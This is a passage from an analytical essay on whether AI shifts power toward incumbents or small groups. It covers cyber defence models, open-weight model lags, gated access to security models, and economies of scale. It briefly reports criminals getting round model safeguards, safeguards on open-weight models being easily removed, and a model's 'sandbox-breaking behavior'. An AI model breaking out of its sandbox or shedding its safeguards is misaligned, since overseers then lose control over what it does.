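A unit of defence does more than a unit of attack when the value is below 1, and less when it is above 1. N is the number of entry points, α is the potency of the attacker's AI, and δ₀ is the effectiveness of the defender's. The defender can process s signals, which are traces of suspicious activity. The exponent ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how thinly that capacity is spread as entry points multiply. The parameter γ, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a signal at one entry point helps the defender at the others.

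Suppose R₀ is 0.5 for a company with one entry point. With 20 entry points, R₀ rises to 10 if analysts divide their time equally among them (ρ = 1) and a signal from one doesn't help at any other (γ = 0). Even a little sharing lowers R₀ substantially, to 3.4 when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0.5, R₀ is just below 1. If every signal helps everywhere (γ = 1), R₀ is 0.5 regardless of the number of entry points. A company can also avoid the problem by automating its monitoring so well that new entry points don't stretch its capacity (ρ = 0).

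Large organizations seem better placed to do this, since they can pay for a single monitoring system and have more activity to learn from. But in Bono's model, spending on defence has a drawback that the formula for R₀ doesn't include. Once the defender has deployed AI, the attacker gains from learning to defeat it, and this gain grows with the amount there is to defeat. The ratio can therefore move against a defender as it invests more. The model is theoretical, and Bono doesn't estimate the six quantities from data, so it shows what could change the balance but not what the balance is for any real company.

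Bono also argues, without deriving it formally, that companies will spend too much on private defence and too little on sharing signals with each other. Private defence works partly by diverting attackers to other targets. A company that shares its signals helps everyone who uses them but receives only part of the benefit. If he is right, a strong company's defences may harm a weak one.

### Defenders who don't keep up

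Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats finding a flaw as the same thing as fixing it, but many organizations leave known flaws open for months. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these organizations "trailing-edge". They run old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install updates, while "leading-edge" companies such as Google spend heavily on security and can change quickly. Slow defenders seem to be common. In UK government figures that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

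Most low-value targets have escaped serious attacks because the skilled people needed to attack them were scarce. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer costs $10,000 and has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $50,000. The expected return is $5,000, so a rational criminal won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the manufacturer's defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect this change in costs to expose many organizations that had relied on being too unimportant to attack.

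They also expect attackers to act sooner after a software maker announces a flaw. One of the two used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to help turn several published descriptions of serious flaws into working attacks within hours. If a company takes two months to install a fix, that delay matters more than the day an attacker saves. But a company that takes a week, which used to be quick, may now be too slow.

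Large organizations aren't necessarily leading-edge. The credit-reporting company Equifax had security staff and regular audits when intruders stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax installed fixes, and the company had not dealt with them. The intruders got in through a known flaw in an old application that staff had overlooked, and Equifax took 76 days to notice.

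AI could have helped Equifax find that application by keeping an inventory of the company's systems and matching it against newly announced flaws. Murphy and Stone expect slow organizations to struggle with such tools, because each has its own mix of old systems and needs skilled staff to fit the tools to it. These organizations will get some benefit with little effort, for example when a software supplier uses AI to remove flaws before shipping a product. Murphy and Stone's prediction of a surge in attacks rests on an argument about costs, and its main examples, from 2017, predate today's AI. It still needs evidence that attacks on slow organizations have risen more than attacks on well-defended ones.

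If the prediction is correct, small criminal groups' use of AI may strengthen some incumbents. A start-up with no security staff is more exposed to attack than a large competitor with hundreds, and a month offline could ruin the start-up. The criminal group would gain absolute capability, while the large competitor would gain power relative to the start-up without doing anything.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also judged that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that were more vulnerable. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. The time between the announcement of a flaw and its use in attacks had already fallen to days.

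The NCSC thought highly capable states would gain the most among attackers, because only they had the money, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected criminals to try to get around the safeguards on existing models and sell the results as a service. This would help novices, who start with little skill. A novice may improve by a larger proportion than a state and still be able to do far less, but what the novice can do may be enough to get into a trailing-edge company.

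In November 2025 Anthropic reported an AI-assisted espionage campaign and attributed it to a state-backed group. This fits the NCSC's view that states would lead, but it is only one case, and states conduct espionage anyway. A better test would compare what states and criminals achieved with the same model.

The weakest part of the NCSC assessment is now probably its judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* that AI agents are rapidly improving at realistic attack scenarios. If an agent can replace the skilled people an advanced attack needs, expertise would no longer be a reason for states to gain the most from AI, although they would still have more money and better intelligence about their targets.

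In a 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said the agency judged that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale across critical infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting such infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that about three-quarters involved states. Computer Weekly places the 200 incidents between January and May, which would make the rate more than twice as high. Both accounts cover power, water, hospitals and similar services, which states have particular reasons to target, so they can't show who is attacking small manufacturers. Horne said that many significant incidents were still possible because organizations lacked basic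 protections, and those protections would work against small groups as well as states.

### Disrupting and ruling

The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment to release them. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, but brought in only about $250,000, so the victims lost around $16,000 for every dollar the attackers received. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the attackers only needed to find organizations that hadn't installed it. They did enormous damage without gaining much money or any control over the organizations they hit. Investigators attributed the attack to North Korea, which is a state rather than a small group, and its purpose is still unclear.

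Control is harder because it has to last. A government needs officials to carry out its orders and taxpayers to pay every year, and a company has to keep supplying its customers. Someone who steals a company's data gets neither its staff nor its customers. After its breach, Equifax replaced three senior executives, paid at least $380 million in compensation and rebuilt its security division, but it stayed in business. Even if the breach had driven its clients away, they would have needed another credit-reporting company, which the intruders couldn't have provided.

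Attacks can also make incumbents stronger. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to increase security spending sharply after a successful attack, so a method that worked once may be harder to use again. Governments may respond with new powers of surveillance or arrest. Lohn observes that many experts regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible, though that may understate the value of the information attackers collect. An attack on a hospital that restores its records in a day still causes harm, but it gives the attacker no additional control over how the hospital is run.

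A small group can still gain influence through harm or obstruction, because people will pay or compromise to avoid them. A residents' group that can delay every building permit may get a developer to add a park that the residents couldn't have built themselves. Lohn makes a similar point about small countries, which may gain influence by threatening the many digital targets of a more advanced one. The group must also be able to stop the harm, or the other side has no reason to give way. The residents can do this by withdrawing their objections. A gang can promise only that its own members will leave a company alone, so if AI gives 50 other gangs the same ability, paying one of them does very little to protect the company.

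## Whether both sides have the same AI

Two organizations that subscribe to the same AI service may not have the same AI. What each one gets depends on how good a model it can obtain, when it can obtain it, how much computation it can pay for, and whether the seller lets it use everything the model can do. A three-person company might rent the best model on the day of its release but be able to afford only one attempt at a problem that its rival attempts a thousand times. A criminal gang with plenty of money might find no seller willing to serve it and have to use a model that is several months old.

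### Falling costs and lasting leads

AI can become cheaper for everyone without the leaders losing their lead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain. Their model concerns training, the expensive process that produces an AI model in the first place. An organization invests i dollars in computation. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. Combining these steps gives

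p = f(i)

where p is performance, something directly measurable such as accuracy on a set of test images. A capability, such as being able to write working software, appears once performance is high enough.

The function f improves over time. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition. Training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

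Pilz and colleagues divide the consequences into an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, which helps the largest investor as well as the smallest.

Suppose performance rises by ten points whenever investment or efficiency grows tenfold. (Pilz and colleagues don't specify the shape of the function relating investment and efficiency to performance, but they note that returns usually diminish.) An individual invests $10,000, a company $1 million and a leading developer $100 million, and a valuable capability requires 90 points.

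| Efficiency compared with the start | Individual | Company | Leading developer | Cost of reaching 90 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 40 | 60 | 80 | $1 billion |
| 10 times | 50 | 70 | 90 | $100 million |
| 1,000 times | 70 | 90 | 110 | $1 million |
| 100,000 times | 90 | 110 | 130 | $10,000 |

Everyone eventually gets the capability, but the developer gets it first and has no competition until the company catches up. When the individual reaches 90 points, the developer is 40 points ahead, as it was at the start.

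A performance ceiling breaks this pattern. If nothing above 110 points is useful, the company has caught up with the developer by the bottom row, and the individual will do so after another hundredfold gain in efficiency. A ceiling can be technical, when a model has already extracted all the information about the task from its data, or practical, when the model keeps improving but nobody benefits. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth very little. Steeply diminishing returns can have much the same effect as a ceiling.

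Other complications favour the leaders. The basic model holds everyone's investment constant, but large developers have increased theirs much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Developers have also become reluctant to publish their methods, so their f may be better than their followers'. Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to bring large rewards where all the value comes from beating an opponent, as in high-speed trading or a lawsuit.

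Few small groups train large models, though. Most rent access to one or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has released. Renting removes the effect of customers' unequal training budgets, because the seller spreads the cost of training over all of them. A three-person firm can use the 130-point model on the same day as a company with 3,000 staff. The 40-point gap in the table still matters to anyone who wants to compete with the developer.

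Ceilings apply to customers as well as developers, because if a task doesn't benefit from a better model, it makes no difference who trained that model. The access and performance effects also apply to customers, with i now standing for money spent on running a model. As prices fall, a small customer can do what only a large one could afford before, and the large one can do more as well. A customer also needs the seller's consent, which a developer does not.

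### How far behind open-weight models are

A group that can't get the seller's consent to use a closed model, or doesn't want to depend on it, can use an open-weight model. It becomes independent of the seller but accepts the lag between open-weight and closed models. That lag matters little to a small firm that is happy to rent a closed model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It compared the models using an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them repeatedly from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as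 having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model's main score to be strictly higher would increase the lag to six months.

Even that estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results.

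As of 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days before that date, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily because no better open model appeared. Lags measured at launch are therefore shorter than the average lag users experience. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

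The lag may get longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models. The United States has tightened their access to rented chips, and American companies have made it harder to distill their models, which means training another model on their outputs. On the index that Tom's Hardware uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. The gap looks much smaller on the index that Raschka uses, where the same models score 337 and 368.

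Neither index has a natural zero, so the percentage gaps mean little, but the size of the gap clearly depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, which produces both indexes, had recently rebuilt the one with the wider gap so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The wider gap fits Epoch's warning about private benchmarks, though Tom's Hardware also points to a jump in ability among Western developers.

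In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for models from most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

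Later evidence makes that less certain. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested another model, Kimi K3, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. AISI had warned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April.

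A group that can download a model can't necessarily run it. The open-weight models that often fit on a user's own machine, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, score 20 on the index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. A group without large computers must use one of these or pay a hosting company to run a larger model. The company could refuse, but anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so a single refusal matters less.

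A few months can matter a great deal or hardly at all. If a tenants' group needs a model that can read a lease, it can wait four months and will then have one for good. If two firms are racing to patent the same molecule, four months may decide the race. A lag that stays at four months also doesn't mean that followers are catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks

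2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long as open ones can. While the lag and the doubling time stay the same, so will that ratio, but the difference in hours will keep growing. Mozilla, which favours open models, also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The evidence since then is mixed, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had an unusually short lag at launch but a large deficit on the rebuilt index.

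### Who may use the whole model

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is mainly for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they cost the same. But Fable blocks requests for high-risk security work and most biology research. When it blocks a security request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Two customers can therefore pay the same price and get answers from different models.

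This hardly matters for most customers, because a firm that writes hospital bids will rarely ask for anything Fable blocks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 60 percent fewer security requests than its predecessor. The restriction matters more to firms that test computer systems. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 is newer than the model that answers the requests Fable blocks. However, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code without joining the vetting programme.

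Governments can also decide who gets access. The US order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable in June 2026 also covered Mythos 5. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organizations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the network-equipment company Cisco, had kept a preview version throughout, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

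Size and official standing did not decide who got access. ENISA, a public agency, fared worse than some private firms. Anthropic's programme for Mythos 5 at first had no Indian members, although India has some of the world's largest software companies. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a Jaipur company with more than 3,500 employees announced in November that it had gained access. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced later that month that Mythos 5.2 was open to vetted security teams in the American public sector on a government cloud service. These organizations all have a legal identity and an employer's name that a seller can check. Established organizations usually have both, and a start-up can acquire them, but an underground movement can't.

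OpenAI similarly restricts access to some models. In August 2026 it split Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers and gave the higher one a more powerful model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. Astra itself refuses some security requests. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers in the higher tier, and its early users included Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026 (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*).

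OpenAI has also set up a $1 billion programme to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. A small water company could therefore get better security tools than a richer firm that isn't eligible. But some independent researchers say the limits on Daybreak's lower tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

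The complaint is plausible. AISI tested open-weight models and found that their safeguards were barely an obstacle, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Someone without permission to use the best model in full can therefore choose between a restricted version of it and an unrestricted model that is about half a year older. The restricted model is clearly better for ordinary office work, but the older one may be better for security work, and it is available to people whom no vetting programme would accept.

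### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, whether the customer is a student or a bank. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. It also pointed out that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. This is the access effect for customers, since a given level of performance becomes cheap over time but the best available performance stays expensive.

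The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished task, because models need different numbers of tokens to do the same work. In AISI's figures, the closed model Opus 4.5 cost about 70 times as much as the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro for a run of 100 million tokens ($85 against $1.19). On a separate set of shorter tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost only about 45 times as much per task ($12.50 against $0.28).

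On hard tasks, a customer may have to pay for many failed attempts before one succeeds. Suppose each attempt costs $10, attempts are independent, and a small group has $100 to spend while a large company has $1,000. The group can make ten attempts and the company 100. If the price then falls by 90 percent, the group can make 100 attempts and the company 1,000.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Small group, before | Large company, before | Small group, after | Large company, after |
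|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

On the easiest task, the small group had nearly caught up before the price fell. On the middle one, the lower price closes most of the gap, because the company's chance of success can't rise above 100 percent. On the hardest one, the company stays almost ten times as likely as the small group to succeed, and its lead grows from 0.9 percentage points to 8.5. The same fall in price therefore evens the two sides' chances on some tasks, but not on those that hardly anyone can do yet.

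Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one worked. A computer can check whether an attack on a test system succeeded or whether a formal proof is valid, so a rich customer can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. But a person would have to read a thousand drafts of a legal brief to find the best one, and cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of that person's time.

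Real projects with checkable results can be expensive. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. TechCrunch put the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Many small groups could pay for one exploit at these prices, but few could pay for a project as large as OpenAI's.

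Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős test allowed $300 per problem. At that rate, a student with $3,000 could attempt ten problems once each, while a company with $3 million could use the same model, at the same price per token, to attempt 100 problems 100 times each.

Some direct evidence suggests that a given model can do more with a bigger budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of a study of hacking tasks, reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex on the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens, that length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself, so the figure probably overstates the effect of longer runs alone.

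More tokens can't always make up for a weaker model. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Either way, someone limited to that model would have gained little by spending more on longer runs.

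### When a cheap model is good enough

Most work is very different from finding flaws in an operating system. A shop needs a clear reply to a customer, and a charity needs a grant report without mistakes. If a cheap model does these things well, a rival that spends a hundred times as much gains almost nothing from the extra spending. Pilz and colleagues describe this practical ceiling, which may apply to much of what small groups want from AI.

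The range of work below that ceiling seems to be growing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025. By August 2026, they thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming and multi-step office tasks that had made Anthropic rich. PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro even beat GPT-6 Astra on one financial research benchmark. Mozilla goes further, saying that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours.

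Mozilla's claim is probably too strong, because it relies on the length of task that a model completes half the time, and a 50% success rate is too low for work such as preparing tax returns. The claim is more convincing for tasks much shorter than eight hours, where success rates are higher. Users can also check the work and try again, which costs little when the model is cheap.

A cheap model also stops being good enough when a rival's spending raises the standard. If a competitor for a hospital contract pays for 50 drafts, has its lawyers choose the best and uses Mythos to find every flaw it can in the software, a merely competent bid that used to win may start to lose.

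## What large organizations can add to cheap cognition

The same answer from the same AI service can be worth far more to a large organization than to a small one. If the answer improves results by 1 percent, a company with $1 billion of activity a year gains $10 million, while a firm with $1 million gains $10,000. If the analysis costs $20,000, only the large company should buy it.

Large firms can benefit from an informational economy of scale, because a firm pays for a piece of information once and can apply it to everything it does. *Informational Economies of Scale* (Wilson, 1975) showed that when firms can buy information about technology, size can be an advantage even where making more units doesn't lower the production cost of each one. Better information justifies a larger operation, which in turn justifies buying better information. In Wilson's examples, these two effects together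 leave no limit on the best size for a firm.

Firms stop growing partly because they lose information and effort in their own hierarchies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that these limits may apply only to human organizations. If AI agents coordinate better than people do, which is far from certain, a few large firms could operate across many industries. Some evidence suggests that size already helps firms use information. *Information consumption and size in firms* (2022) found that the typical large firm reads more articles per employee than a small one, though reading more doesn't necessarily mean profiting more.

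But cheaper analysis can also shrink the advantage of size. Suppose firms can buy a series of studies, all at the same price. The first improves a firm's results by 1 percent of its activity, and each later study adds half as much as the one before. Each firm buys studies until the next one would cost more than it brings in.

| Price of each study | Firm with $1 million of activity | Company with $1 billion of activity |
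|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Buys none, gains nothing | Buys 9, gains 2.00% |
| $200 | Buys 6, gains 1.97% | Buys 16, gains 2.00% |

At the lower price, the small firm pays $1,200 for its six studies and keeps a gain of about 1.85 percent. The company still gains about a thousand times as many dollars, but the two proportional gains are now almost equal. Before the price fell, only the company gained anything. The result depends on how quickly additional studies become less useful. If the tenth study were nearly as useful as the first, the company would keep profiting from studies that the small firm couldn't justify.

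*AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that industries that depend on AI will tend to become concentrated, because a model is expensive to build and cheap to run for one more user. This argument is more convincing for the companies that build models than for the customers who rent them.

### Profits from an idea that is easy to copy

To gain more than proportionally from AI, an incumbent needs something that makes AI more valuable to it and that a small group can't easily get. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, asked why inventors often earn little from their inventions while imitators and customers do well. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as the factories, distribution and service needed to make and sell it.

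The classic case is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. According to Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later version of his article, the scanner was more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so they needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. Competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In October 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and in the same year the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover. (A new American rule had also cut the market by requiring approval for expensive equipment, so the missing service network may not explain everything.)

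A small firm with a clever use for AI may be in EMI's position. Suppose the three-person firm that sells scheduling software learns to predict staff absences with an AI model and charges hospitals $5,000 a year for the predictions. It earns $20,000 a year from four hospitals. Its large competitor copies the idea within a month, using the same model, and earns $2 million a year from 400 hospitals. If hospitals accept predictions only from a supplier with a certified records system, which the small firm lacks, the competitor gets all the revenue.

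Only some complementary assets give their owner this kind of advantage. Teece calls an asset generic if it needs no tailoring to the innovation, like most equipment in a running-shoe factory. An innovator can usually rent such assets on reasonable terms. He calls an asset cospecialized if it and the innovation depend on each other. Cospecialized assets are harder to obtain by contract, because someone has to make an investment that becomes worthless if the deal breaks down.

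In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) apply this distinction to companies that sell AI products for fields such as law and accounting. They classify computing power as generic because anyone can rent it. The cospecialized assets are a licensed professional's signature, regulated procedures, the evidence that makes a conclusion defensible in court, and the official records an AI system must read and update. They think owning these assets matters most where a general-purpose model can do much the same work with ordinary prompting. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) calls them accountability assets because they are mainly used to defend decisions already made.

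Licences are therefore a mixed blessing for incumbents. An AI system can prepare an audit, but a licensed accountant must sign it. A company with a thousand accountants can sign more audits than a start-up with none. But a start-up can hire one accountant, and if AI has done most of the preparation, one may be enough for quite a lot of audits. A licence protects an incumbent well only when there are few of them or they are slow to get. (A state's legal authority is the extreme case, since no rival can buy it.)

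Small firms can hire outside accountants more easily than they can get access to customers. Teece quotes a participant in the 1980s personal computer industry who said that many manufacturers couldn't get shelf space, and that distribution was "where the profit and the power are". AI lets a small firm write more sales letters, but its rivals can do the same, and buyers have no more time to read them.

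Data look less secure as an advantage. In the model in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019), large firms generate more data and so tend to grow larger still. But *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that additional data improve predictions by less and less. A hospital supplier with ten million staffing records may predict absences only slightly better than one with a million. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) points out that AI helps everyone extract value from public information, while raising the returns to firms uniquely placed to exploit what they know. On that view, private data matter most when public sources offer no substitute.

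Large companies keep their advantages in capital and reputation when the cost of writing software falls. In a statement on the Microsoft antitrust case, the economist Kenneth Arrow said that nearly all the cost of producing software is in designing it, which favours companies with large sales. Stanford University's *Increasing Returns to Scale in the Software Industry* quotes him adding two other fixed costs, risking a lot of capital and building a reputation. AI cuts the design cost, which helps new firms, but it does much less to reduce the other two. Many cheap new products could even make a familiar name more valuable to nervous buyers.

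A small firm can sometimes gain credibility from a larger partner. A contract with IBM gave the young Microsoft "instant credibility", according to a source Teece cites. But he warns that a partner may learn the innovator's technology and then compete with the innovator. The larger firm also does not always have the complementary assets that matter most. When Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, many small firms with lower manufacturing costs quickly copied it.

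The advantage of large organizations also depends on the kind of AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) notes that AI that interprets images or other signals from the physical world requires equipment and engineers, while generative AI is often easier to adopt. In one of its examples, a town administration uses a standard AI assistant for letters and minutes, and the difficulty is getting staff to change how they write. Large organizations should have a smaller advantage in that work than in using cameras to inspect a production line, for example. Developing something new with generative AI is harder and takes considerable managerial capacity.

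Two studies of firms found different patterns in who gains from AI. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used employees' résumés to estimate how much firms invested in AI before generative AI became common. Firms that invested grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and the growth was concentrated among larger firms. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, tracked when firms installed AI products and found that adopters later patented more than non-adopters. Those gains were not concentrated among larger firms, and they were stronger in firms with a narrower range of business. Both findings can be true, because a small firm may patent as many extra ideas as its size would suggest and still lose most of the sales to a company with more customers, as EMI did. The studies also measured AI differently, so comparing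 them can't confirm Teece's explanation.

### The bottleneck that the large side reaches first

Complementary assets are a reason to expect incumbents to gain more from AI, but they are also the basis of the strongest reply. A small group may already have some capital, equipment or customers that it can't use fully because it lacks expert help. In the simplest model of this, output is the smaller of two inputs:

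output = min(cognition, capital)

Here, cognition means expert work of every kind, and capital means everything else the organization needs. A small group with cognition of 2 and capital of 10 produces 2, and most of its capital goes unused. A large organization with cognition of 800 and capital of 1,000 produces 800. Suppose both now adopt the same AI, which multiplies their cognition by the same factor.

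| Cognition multiplied by | Small group's output | Large organization's output | Small group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 800 | 0.25% |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.40% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.99% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.99% |

The two sides grow at the same rate until the large organization runs out of capital, after its cognition has risen by only a quarter. From then on, only the small group benefits. By the time it runs out of capital too, its output has risen fivefold and its share has almost quadrupled, from 0.25 percent to 0.99 percent. Removing the bottleneck therefore shifts relative power, even though both sides have identical AI and use it equally well. This contradicts the premise that incumbents' capability grows by at least as large a proportion as the small group's. The hospital supplier reached a similar limit because it was already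 bidding in all 60 tenders.

The shift then stops, because the small group has 0.99 percent of the capital and can't produce more than 0.99 percent of the output, however good AI becomes. Its rival is still a hundred times larger. To go further, the small group needs more capital, which may now be easier to raise because investors can see that its output has grown fivefold. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, small firms that are good at using data can overtake traditional incumbents if somebody finances their losses while they grow.

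The same formula can favour the incumbent. Suppose a small consultancy has cognition of 8 and capital of 10, while a bank has cognition of 200 and capital of 1,000. The consultancy produces 8 and the bank produces 200, so the consultancy has 3.8 percent of the total. If cognition becomes abundant, they produce 10 and 1,000, and the consultancy's share falls to 0.99 percent. The bank gains more because it had more capital it couldn't use for lack of experts, even in proportion to its output. A small group gains relative to a rival only if it had less cognition for its other resources than the rival did.

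The model also assumes that no amount of one input can replace the other. Suppose instead that AI can do part of the work of capital, for example by simulating products so that a firm builds fewer prototypes. Output might then be the square root of cognition times capital. Multiplying both sides' cognition by five would multiply both outputs by 2.24 and leave their shares unchanged. Real organizations probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The case for small groups is strongest where they have something valuable that they couldn't use, as when a church has 300 willing volunteers and nobody to organize them.

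### Experts who are no longer scarce

A large expert staff can be the incumbent's main advantage. Suppose a company sells market research for $100 million a year, spends $80 million on 400 analysts and makes $20 million. Few rivals can afford to hire a comparable staff before they have sold anything. If AI can then do the same work for $2 million, the company could make $98 million, as long as it has no new competitors. But anyone with $2 million can now offer the same research. If competition pushes the company's revenue down to $10 million, most of the benefit goes to its customers, and its profit falls to $8 million, less than half of what it was, even though AI cut its costs by 97.5 percent.

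Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, offer a model of how expertise loses value. On a task that AI can help with, a worker's output is

y = hφ + αA

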